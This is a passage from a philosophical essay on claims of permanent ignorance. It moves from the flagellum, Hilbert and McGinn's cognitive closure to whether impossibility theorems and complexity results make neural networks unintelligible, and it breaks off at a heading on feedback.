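More recently, Michael Behe compared the flagellum, a bacterial tail, to a mousetrap. He claimed that evolution could not have built the flagellum one part at a time because natural selection "can only choose systems that are already working" (quoted in Bebbington).

Behe's critics answered that an unfinished flagellum might do something other than swim. A set of proteins at the base of the flagellum pushes the building material for the tail out through a hollow tube. Some disease-causing bacteria use a similar device, called a type III secretion system, to inject proteins into their hosts' cells. According to *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses*, seven of the eight proteins in the flagellum's export device also occur in the injector. So a large part of the flagellum can be useful to a bacterium without a tail.

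Behe replied that a second use for some of the parts does not show how the whole flagellum evolved, and he still wants to see the steps from a simpler device to a working motor. The injector was probably not one of those steps. Abby and Rocha (2012), in *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum*, compared more than 1,000 genomes and concluded that injectors evolved from flagella. *Computational prediction shines light on type III secretion origins* cites other studies suggesting that both came from a common ancestor. *Loss of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Switch Complex upon Cell Lysis* describes a widely held view that the flagellum started as an even older secretion system and gained its rod, hook and filament later, as genes were duplicated and diverged.

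Behe's argument fails despite this order of events. Abby and Rocha also reconstructed an intermediate device that lacked parts essential for swimming and has descendants in living bacteria. If a flagellum can lose those parts and still be useful, Behe was wrong to say that it is useless with any part missing.

Biologists haven't finished the history that Behe asks for, and Andrianova, Dobbins and colleagues (2025), in *FliO is an evolutionarily conserved yet diversified core component*, call our understanding of flagellar evolution incomplete. A flagellum takes about 50 proteins, and only about half of them occur in all or nearly all bacteria with flagella. The study also shows that FliO, the one export protein that the injector doesn't share, is a core part. Surveys of genomes had missed it in many of these bacteria because it varies so much from one species to another. Behe's reason for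 thinking stepwise evolution impossible has failed, and his defenders can point only to gaps in the history, which are much weaker evidence.

### A claim that has lasted

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no general method can decide every mathematical statement, so mathematicians do not expect anyone to find one.

Turing, like Comte, was ruling out every possible method, including those nobody had thought of. But he first defined a method as a set of instructions so explicit that a simple machine could carry them out, which let him prove something about all such methods at once. Comte had no definition of "any means whatsoever", so he could not check that he had covered them all. Turing's definition seems unlikely to leave anything out, because Church and others defined the idea in very different ways and all the definitions turned out to cover the same methods.

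David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, had hoped for a general method. But according to James T. Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* (2014), he had also said in 1900 that mathematicians can settle a problem either by solving it or by proving that no solution is possible. By that standard, Church and Turing settled the matter. Hilbert believed that every definite mathematical problem could be settled one way or the other, but admitted that nobody had proved this.

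### Why a list of refuted predictions is a biased sample

Hilbert was much bolder in 1930, when he brought up Comte's mistake about the stars in a speech in his home city of Königsberg. According to the University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert*, he said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there is no such thing. In a radio address soon afterwards, in Smith's translation, he rejected permanent ignorance in mathematics and added that in his opinion there was none in natural science either. The day before the Königsberg speech, at another meeting in the city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced a theorem that made Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics impossible.

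Hilbert drew a very large conclusion from one example. More examples of mistakes like Comte's would not have helped him much, because a claim of permanent ignorance is much easier to refute than to confirm. A discovery may refute a false claim, but if the claim is true, people go on not knowing, and the question is hard to distinguish from one that nobody has answered yet.

Suppose that philosophers in 1850 declared 100 questions unanswerable and were right about 50 of them. Scientists have since answered 20 of the other 50. A historian who collects the cases with a known outcome will find only those 20, and the philosophers were wrong about all of them. But they were right about 50 of the 80 questions that are still open, or 63 per cent.

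A proof can confirm a claim of permanent ignorance, as Pierre Wantzel's did for trisecting angles. But people tend to remember such results as theorems rather than as pessimistic predictions that came true.

A list of only the old riddles that are still unsolved is also a biased sample, because it leaves out those that scientists have solved, such as what stars are made of.

It would be better to choose the claims before looking at how they turned out. The Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond ended an 1872 speech with the Latin word *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". In 1880 he applied it to three things: the ultimate nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. Physicists now know much more about matter than he did, but philosophers still disagree about whether physics tells us what matter is or only how it behaves. The origin of motion has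 become part of the question of how the universe began, which is also open, and there is no agreed explanation of sensation. So none of his three claims has clearly been refuted. Three claims by one man are a tiny sample, and "ultimate nature" is so vague that perhaps no discovery could refute a claim about it. Still, starting from his list gives a very different impression from starting with Comte.

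In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) uses history more carefully than Hilbert did, because her examples include problems that people underestimated as well as ones they overestimated. Astronomers once thought that a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was a minor problem, but explaining it took Einstein's new theory of gravity. Before 1953, many biologists believed that they had to learn how proteins fold before they could learn how parents pass traits to their offspring. The structure of DNA provided the basic explanation of inheritance first, and protein folding was still unsolved when Churchland wrote. Computer programs can now predict the folded shape of most proteins, but that doesn't explain how a protein reaches that shape. Churchland concludes that people who know little about a subject are bad at judging which of its problems are hard.

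### Du Bois-Reymond on consciousness

Du Bois-Reymond's claim about sensation has caused the most argument of the three. He argued that even someone who knew everything physical about the brain couldn't explain consciousness, rather than inferring that it was inexplicable because nobody had explained it.

Du Bois-Reymond borrowed an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined a mind that knows the position of every atom and all the forces at work, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. Du Bois-Reymond called this kind of knowledge astronomical, and thought it the most complete knowledge of a physical system that anyone could have. If we had it for a muscle, he argued, we would understand perfectly how the muscle contracts, and we could understand a person in dreamless sleep just as well. But once the sleeper began to dream, astronomical knowledge would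 no longer be enough. We would know only how the atoms moved, and that would not explain why someone feels pain or tastes something sweet. Even a mind that could build a second Julius Caesar atom by atom, with the same ambitions and memories, would not understand how the copy could think.

This is a much better argument than Comte's, because it allows for any amount of progress in studying the brain. But a list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in Weinberg's glass of water doesn't include temperature either. Physicists can calculate the temperature from such a list because somebody worked out how temperature relates to the motion of molecules. Du Bois-Reymond had to show that nobody could ever work out a similar relation for pain, and mostly he just said it was inconceivable.

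He also argued from the conservation of energy that a physical cause goes entirely into its physical effect, so nothing is left to produce a sensation. This assumes that a sensation is something in addition to what happens in the brain, which people who think sensations are brain processes would deny.

Near the end of his speech, he wondered whether understanding what matter really is would also let us understand how it can feel. He called this the simplest hypothesis but thought we could never find out whether it was true.

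### A mind closed to the answer

The philosopher Colin McGinn starts from a similar thought in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He thinks that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, but that human beings can't form the concepts needed to understand it. He calls this *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey's mind, for example, is presumably closed to electrons.

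McGinn draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. The idea behind the distinction is that minds are products of biology, just as bodies are, and that each kind of mind is good at some things and bad at others. If so, it would be surprising if our species could answer every question it can ask. But the distinction doesn't tell us which questions are mysteries, because a mystery looks the same as a problem nobody has solved yet. McGinn therefore needs a separate argument that consciousness is a mystery, which runs roughly as follows:

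1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains why the brain is conscious. Otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. People could form the concept of P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining their own experience will not give them the concept. It acquaints them with pains and colours, but not with how pains and colours depend on the brain.
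4. Looking at the brain will not do it either. The senses show us things in space, and no spatial property could make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
5. Theorizing about what they see in the brain will also fail. Scientists form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, as they got the concept of a molecule by thinking of very small objects. To explain physical observations, they never need anything but more physical concepts.
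6. Human minds are therefore closed to P.

McGinn calls the principle behind the fifth step *homogeneity*. He doesn't think more intelligence would help, because our descendants would be just as stuck if they formed concepts the same way. But he leaves open whether a very different mind could succeed, such as one that thought about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on the senses or introspection. Du Bois-Reymond was more pessimistic, since he thought even Laplace's all-knowing mind would fail.

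### The charge of arguing from ignorance

Churchland accuses philosophers who set consciousness apart from other problems of using ignorance as a premise. Her main target is David Chalmers, who called consciousness "the hard problem", but she places McGinn in the same tradition. She says that adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" doesn't help, because this is only a fact about the speaker. Her high-school biology teacher could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules, and took this as evidence that biology and chemistry would never explain life.

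She also points out that it isn't clear what counts as imagining an explanation. Suppose someone can imagine how the brain coordinates movement but not how it produces consciousness. Asked how they imagine movement works, they may say only that sensory neurons affect other neurons, which affect motor neurons. An explanation that vague is just as easy to imagine for consciousness.

McGinn replied to a later version of the charge in The New York Review of Books in 2014. He said he had never inferred future ignorance from present ignorance, and had argued from specific features of consciousness and human intelligence. His 1989 article supports him. In it he calls the long history of failure suggestive but hardly conclusive, then gives a separate argument. If its premises are true, that argument shows a limit on what human minds can do, which is a legitimate way to support an unintelligibility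 claim.

The comparisons he offered in 2014 are less convincing. One is that an ordinary person who can remember a seven-digit number will never be able to memorize a thousand-digit one. That may be true, but the same person can easily write it down.

Another claim is that a man born blind will never understand what colour is. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Churchland objected that nobody should expect an explanation of an experience to produce the experience, any more than understanding pregnancy makes someone pregnant. McGinn replied that she had misread him. He meant that the blind man would not understand colour vision by learning about the brain, because he has never experienced colour. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that people can't explain experiences they do have. In 1989 McGinn used a similar case, the experiences of bats, to argue that we could never have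 a fully general theory of consciousness, even if we could solve the problem in our own case.

### Dennett's objection

Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, agrees that some things may be forever beyond human understanding, but thinks McGinn has not shown that consciousness is one of them. He says the example of a monkey that cannot understand electrons is a poor one, because the monkey doesn't understand the question either and isn't puzzled by it, whereas we do understand the question about consciousness. He asks McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand its answer.

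In his article, McGinn imagines a mind of the sort David Hume described, whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. Such a mind could wonder about the things it saw, but it could never form the idea of an atom. The example seems coherent and shows that a mind could be in the position McGinn describes, but it isn't evidence that ours is.

Dennett also says that we have expanded our brains' powers with language, pencil and paper, and computers. Few people could do long division without these tools. This is a good reply to the thousand-digit number example, but it has less force against McGinn's main argument that people lack the right kind of concept, rather than memory or speed.

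But Dennett thinks that scientists have been developing new kinds of concepts as well. McGinn had written that explaining consciousness would require a level of description between experience and the physical brain. Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already have one, the level of software, and that McGinn rejected it without examining it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubts that it is enough. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, he says that computation may well explain how a physical thing can be rational, but that the better we understand this, the less we can see how being rational is connected with being conscious.

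### The premise that carries the weight

McGinn's argument depends mostly on the homogeneity principle. Many people who reject his conclusion could accept that some property of the brain explains consciousness, that introspection doesn't reveal this property, and that nobody will see it by looking at a brain. McGinn himself says that scientists often explain what they see with things they cannot see, so the question is whether they could discover this property in the same way.

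The history of physics counts against the simplest version of the principle. The quantum state of an electron isn't a smaller version of anything people can see. Physicists formed the concept with the help of mathematics, and McGinn accepts that our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection. He can fall back on a stronger version, that scientists explaining purely physical data will only ever need physical concepts, however abstract.

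But scientists who study consciousness can also ask a volunteer to report when a faint shape becomes visible while a scanner records her brain activity. They then have to explain how her experience and her brain activity are related, and the best explanation might need a concept that neither would have suggested alone. McGinn argues that we can't reach P through introspection or through studying the brain, but this doesn't show that we can't reach it by combining the two.

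He would probably answer that the combination only gives us correlations. In The New York Review of Books he says that neuroscientists may well discover which brain activity gives rise to consciousness, but that this would not explain how it does so. He then needs a reason to think that no concept could ever turn the correlation into an explanation. In 1989 he argued for this mainly by inviting readers to think of a perceptible property of the brain that would make the link seem less mysterious, and predicting that they would fail.

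Churchland's charge is wrong about the argument as a whole but fair at this point, because failing to imagine an explanation is very weak evidence that there isn't one. In 1835 hardly anyone could have imagined that a dark line in sunlight would reveal sodium in the sun. Arias Domínguez (2019) goes further in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* and says that cognitive closure is only an intuition, not properly an argument. That seems too harsh, since McGinn gives premises that people can dispute, but the most important one does rest on an intuition.

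Whether something feels mysterious may also be a poor guide to whether we have explained it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes being unable to find a theory intuitively satisfying from being unable to grasp it at all. Quantum physics may be an example of the first, since physicists can state, test and use it, although Dennett quotes Richard Feynman as saying that nobody understands it. A correct theory of consciousness might likewise leave people as puzzled as before. McGinn considers a similar possibility and rejects it. He thinks that if God handed us P, we would no longer find the link mysterious, which may be true, but he has no way to check.

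McGinn has varied in how strongly he states his conclusion about consciousness. In 1989 he wrote that we cannot solve the problem, and Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes him in 2000 as saying that human intelligence will never solve it. In 2014 he called consciousness a deep mystery that was "possibly" beyond the human intellect, which is about as strong a claim as his argument supports.

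## What do impossibility theorems show about a particular system?

The claims of permanent ignorance that have held up best are mathematical theorems, and people who say that nobody can understand a program or a neural network sometimes cite one. Most of these theorems are *worst-case results*, which prove that no method succeeds, or succeeds quickly, on every system in a large class. Showing a limit on what anyone can know about one particular system in that class requires a further argument.

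### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts from one to ten stops, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number never does. The *halting problem* is to write a checker that takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever". An argument that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper shows that nobody can write one.

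Suppose somebody has written a checker. She can use it inside a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program p and runs the checker to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If the checker prints "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if it prints "runs forever", Contrary stops. When she runs Contrary on its own text, the checker's answer is about that same run, and Contrary does the opposite. The checker is wrong in this case whichever answer it prints, so no checker is right about every program.

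In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from whether programs stop to everything else they do. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, not properties of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

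For example, suppose a method could always determine whether a program computes squares. To find out whether program a stops on input i, we could write a program t that takes a number n, runs a on i, and then returns n × n. If a stops on i, t computes squares. If a runs forever, t never returns anything. Checking whether t computes squares would therefore show whether a stops on i, but no method can determine that for every a and i, so the supposed method cannot exist. With small changes, the same argument works for any other property of behaviour.

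### From every program to this one

Rice's theorem implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether it computes squares. But that doesn't mean nobody can understand a particular program that does. Anyone who can multiply understands a one-line program that takes a number n and returns n × n. They know that it stops on every input, they can predict its output, and they can work out what would happen if somebody replaced the multiplication with an addition.

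Rice's theorem shows that every method for answering a nontrivial yes-or-no question about what programs do fails on some program. To show that a particular program is unintelligible, every method would have to fail on that same program. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question about a single program, because either the method that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right. We may not know which one is right, but Rice's theorem doesn't explain why.

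We can't always tell whether a particular program will ever stop. One program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program stops. Another program could go through every possible proof from the standard axioms of set theory and stop if it found a proof that 0 = 1. If those axioms are consistent, then by a theorem of Gödel's nobody can use them to prove that the program runs forever. That is a real limit on one particular system, but it concerns one question and one set of axioms. Both programs are short, and a programmer can explain exactly how they work even though she can't predict whether they will stop.

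Neither theorem applies to the hospital's mole-sorting network, because it runs through its layers once and stops. If its photographs are 224 pixels square, with three colours and 256 levels of each, the number of possible photographs is finite, though it has more than 360,000 digits. Somebody could in principle answer any question about the network's labels by trying every photograph, but there are too many to try in practice. Any limit on explaining the network therefore has to come from something other than the theorems, such as how long an explanation would have to be or how long it would take to find one.

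### How short can a description be?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. To shorten a string of n bits by more than k bits, you need a program of at most n − k − 1 bits. There is one program of length 0, and there are at most two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, which gives a total of at most

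1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1

There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program prints at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one in 2^k of the strings can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

A neural network's weights may be compressible even though nearly all long strings of bits are not. If each bit had been set by a coin toss, we would have good reason to expect the weights to be incompressible. But training picks out the rare sets of weights that do a job well, and those may be unusual in other ways too. Similarly, novels are readable even though nearly all long strings of letters are gibberish.

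DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program containing the rules, the training procedure and one starting number for the random choices could print all of the network's many millions of weights. That program would be far shorter than the weights, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how the network chooses a move, so a short description isn't enough for understanding. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, doesn't account for how long the program runs or whether a person can reason with it.

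A file of weights also contains information that doesn't affect what the network does. If you swap two units in a layer and move their connections with them, the file changes but every output stays the same. A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in so many ways that about 8,500 bits of the file only record the order. An explanation of the network's behaviour can leave those bits out.

### Why nobody can prove that a large file is incompressible

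Beyond a certain size, it is impossible to prove that a particular file of weights has no short description. This follows from a result Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. For any such system that proves no falsehoods, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than L.

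The reason is that a program could search all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one showing that some particular string has a complexity greater than L, and then print that string. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number L. The axioms and the checker have a fixed length c, and writing down L takes only about log₂ L bits, so the whole program is about c + log₂ L bits long, which is less than L once L is large enough. If the program found such a proof, it would itself be a description of the string shorter than L bits, so the statement proved would be false. The system proves no falsehoods, so the program never finds such a proof.

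For the axioms that most mathematicians use, L is probably well under a million bits, because a proof checker for ordinary set theory takes only a few hundred lines of code. A network of 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. By the counting argument, almost every file of that size has a complexity far above a million bits, but nobody can prove this about any particular file.

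The claim that a given network is incompressible can at best be probable. Someone who made a file by tossing coins has excellent grounds for calling the file incompressible, because she knows how it was made. But someone with a trained network may know only that the usual compression programs failed to shrink it much, and these programs often miss short descriptions that exist. For example, they compress the first million decimal digits of π no better than random digits, although a short program can calculate them all.

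An optimist can't treat the lack of a proof that the network has no short description as evidence that it has one, because that proof would be missing either way. But only the optimist could prove their case, by finding a short description and running it.

Chaitin's bound applies to claims about every possible description, but people can often prove that a system has no short description of a particular kind. Suppose a system takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and prints "odd" if the number of yeses is odd. A *decision tree*, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, needs more than a million endpoints to describe this system, because changing any one input changes the answer and so every path has to include all 20. This is an impossibility theorem about one particular system, yet the system is still easy to explain in a sentence.

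### How long does it take to find an explanation?

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it might take longer than anyone has. Computer scientists sort problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. They call a problem tractable if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Problems in the class *NP* may be hard to solve, but every correct "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the results below depend on that assumption or on similar ones.

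Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to questions people ask about a single decision. They imagined a journal that uses a machine to reject papers. An author might want to know the smallest change that would have got her paper accepted, or which features were enough to get it rejected regardless of the rest, such as having more than ten pages in small type. They compared three kinds of model, each with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The first is the decision diagram, a flow chart in which no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are a special case. The second is the *perceptron*, a single unit that adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total is high enough. The third is a network with several layers of units.

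| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Layered networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this given set of features guarantee the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
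| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is like NP with yes and no exchanged, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than both because it involves a search within a search. For each set of features you consider, you have to look for a way of filling in the others that changes the answer. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. For perceptrons, a fast method can approximate the count as closely as the user likes, but on the usual assumptions no such method exists for layered networks.

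Some layered networks are hard to analyze because layered networks can compute any formula of logic. Suppose each unit replaces a negative total with zero. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is "not". A unit with n inputs, all with a weight of 1, and a constant of −(n − 1) gives 1 only if every input is 1, which is "and". Enough of these units can encode a difficult logical puzzle, so a fast way to answer the question for every network would also solve the puzzle quickly. This doesn't show that training ever produces such a hard network.

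The results for the simpler models in the table show that a class of models can have a hard question without its members being unintelligible. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees an answer is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as models anyone can read. Counting is as hard for perceptrons as for layered networks, in terms of complexity classes, although a perceptron is only a weighted sum. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they suggest that later work should look beyond the worst case.

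Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a trained network by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of units that does a particular job. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find circuits in layered networks. The difficulty depends on whether the circuit has to work only for known inputs or for every possible input.

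| What to find | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u units that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| At most k units that produce input y's output when they take their values from y and the rest of the network runs on other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
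| At most k units that include one from every circuit able to give the output on its own | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| A circuit of any size that gives the output on its own, and one unit it can't do without | polynomial time | open |
| Units that are active for every input on one list and for none on another | polynomial time | open |

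"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and Π₂ᵖ is Σ₂ᵖ with yes and no answers exchanged. For the first four rows, Adolfi and colleagues also show that no fast method always finds a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or as close to the smallest as the user likes. Three kinds of method that allow for chance or occasional errors fail too. Using shallow networks doesn't help. Counting the circuits that can give the output on their own is also hard, so researchers can't easily find out whether such circuits are common enough for a search to find one by chance.

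Some useful problems are easy, though. To find a circuit of the kind in the sixth row, you can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Testing whether removals change the output is manageable when the given set is small, since a set of 20 units has only about a million subsets. No one yet knows whether there is a fast way to find a circuit, whatever its size, that contains no smaller working circuit.

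Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why existing methods have had mixed success, and their explanation seems plausible. One well-known method removes a component whenever doing so makes little difference. It is well suited to finding circuits like those in the sixth row, which can contain units that do nothing and can fail on untested inputs.

It is less clear how far these hardness results apply to real networks. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Much of that evidence consists of disappointing results from current methods, which may miss many of the circuits that exist. NP-complete problems can also be manageable in practice. Engineers routinely use programs that solve logical puzzles with millions of variables, although the general problem is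 NP-complete, and the NP-complete problems in the table can be translated into puzzles of this kind. Other researchers are working on methods with guarantees, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about using such methods to discover circuits automatically.

### Theorems about explanation itself

Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation with much lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model it explains must differ from the model on at least one input. This is almost true by definition. A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves exactly as the model does. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be such a program, so it couldn't be shorter.

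From this and other results, Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error together. But the theorem guarantees an error on only one input, and an error on one input in a billion would be negligible for most purposes. The theorem also doesn't show that any actual network is complex in the relevant sense. A network with billions of weights may behave exactly like a short program, in which case a short explanation could be perfect.

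Another of Rao's theorems makes a much stronger claim, but it is incorrect. It implies that, for a random function from n yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no answer, almost any explanation that is even slightly more than n bits shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With 20 features, the full table has 1,048,576 answers. An explanation that lists all but the last 1,000 and puts "no" for the rest would be nearly 1,000 bits shorter than the table and wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. Errors on a quarter of the inputs become unavoidable only when the explanation is shorter than about a fifth of the table.

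Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that somebody could calculate from the explanation, as precisely as they liked, how probable the model makes each output. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality for a question x and its right answer y is

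surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of y given x

The surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a probability of one in eight gives 3 bits. It is low when the model performs well. The complexity of y given x is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer y when given the question x. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets you calculate the model's probabilities. You can then give every possible answer a code, with shorter codes for more probable answers, as Morse code does for common letters. The code for the right answer is about as long as the surprise. The explanation and the code together describe the right answer, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description.

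For a single question, the inequality sets a very low minimum length for an explanation. The complexity of an answer is never much more than its length, because a program can simply contain the answer. So the minimum can't be much more than the length of the answer. It is at most about a page for a 500-word chatbot reply, and close to zero for the mole network, whose answer is one of two labels.

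Someone could get a stronger limit on explanations of a whole model by treating a million questions as one long question. They would then have to show that the million right answers, taken together, have no short description given the questions, but by Chaitin's argument nobody can prove that beyond a modest size. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can compute the complexity of a real environment in practice. They hypothesize that no short program will do what large models do, and point out that text generation wasn't good enough until large language models arrived. This argument from a failed search is fairly good, since people had tried to generate text in many different ways for decades, but it would be just as good without the theorem.

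Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter, rather than giving up on explaining AI. They leave open what limits apply to partly faithful explanations. The doctor's two tests for the mole network require an account that is right only nine times in ten, so the theorem has no bearing on whether one exists.

### A checklist for impossibility theorems

Before accepting that a theorem makes a particular system unintelligible, it is worth checking four things.

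1. **Does it cover every case, or this one?** Rice's theorem and the hardness results show that every method, or every fast one, fails somewhere. To apply them to the mole network, somebody has to show that it is one of the hard cases. The theorem about decision trees and odd numbers, in contrast, is about one particular system.

2. **Does it rule out approximate answers?** A single mistake is enough to make an explanation fail by the standards of Rao or of Suzuki and Wang. Adolfi and colleagues do rule out some approximations, but only to the size of the smallest circuit. They leave it to later work to study circuits that roughly reproduce the network's output.

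3. **Does it rule out any explanation, or only one of a set size or form?** Nobody needs the smallest possible circuit to understand a network, and a system with no small decision tree may have a one-sentence description. But sometimes the size is part of the claim. The doctor asked for five pages, so a proof that every adequate account of her network takes fifty would settle the matter.

4. **May people redesign the system?** The theorems take the system as given. Nobody can decide whether every program stops, but programmers can choose to write only programs whose loops run a fixed number of times, and all of those stop. Likewise, a hospital that can't explain its network may be able to train another that is easier to explain and nearly as accurate. That wouldn't help a patient who wants to know why the old network called her mole harmless last year.

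## Does complexity itself prevent understanding?

People who call a system unintelligible often mean that it is too complex, not that a theorem rules out understanding it. "Too complex" can mean several things, and people tend to confuse three of them. A system is *sensitive to initial conditions* if a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. It has *feedback* if its parts influence one another in a loop. It is *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. These features don't always occur together, and they cause different problems.

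### A simple rule with an unpredictable path

In 1976 the biologist Robert May popularized the *logistic map*, a simple model of an animal population. If xₙ is the size of generation n as a fraction of the largest possible population, the next generation is

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here r is the growth rate. More animals have more young, but the factor 1 − xₙ reduces the number when the population is crowded. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set r to 4 and compare two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52. The full runs look like this:

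| Step | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0254 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 |
| 5 | 0.0990 | 0.3568 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 |
| 7 | 0.9178 | 0.3012 |
| 8 | 0.3016 | 0.8419 |
| 9 | 0.8426 | 0.5325 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 |

After ten steps one population is at about half its maximum and the other is almost at the maximum. (With these two starting values, the second run happens to stay about one step ahead of the first.)

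Yet the logistic map's rule is not mysterious, and for r = 4 it even has an exact formula. If x₀ = sin²θ, then xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ). The formula gives step 1,000 without calculating the steps before it, so the map is sensitive to its starting value but not irreducible. It also shows that forecasts fail because each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 20 steps an error has grown about a million times, and a forecast for step 1,000 would need a starting value correct to some 300 decimal places.

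Some long-run behavior is still easy to predict. From nearly every starting value, the population spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. A mathematician can explain all of this without being able to predict where a measured population will be after 100 steps.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into the same problem in 1961, when he restarted a computer model of the weather from a printout. The printout gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, and within a few simulated months the new weather no longer resembled the old. Stein and Raidl credit his 1963 paper on air currents with the first thorough study of such a system. Later estimates put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Forecasters therefore run their models many times from slightly different starting points and report how often the runs produce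 rain. They can also explain why a particular storm formed, and nobody concludes that they don't understand storms just because they can't predict whether there will be one on a given day next year.

Sensitivity does make explanations harder to test. Normally, more accurate measurements of the starting state should improve a correct model's predictions. But Stein and Raidl point out that a sensitive model's predictions can get worse when its starting values improve, even if the model is perfect. Scientists then can't tell a wrong model from a right one with slightly wrong data. This mostly affects long forecasts. Meteorologists can still test a model on tomorrow's weather, before the errors grow large, or on long-term averages such as average July rainfall.

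### Feedback

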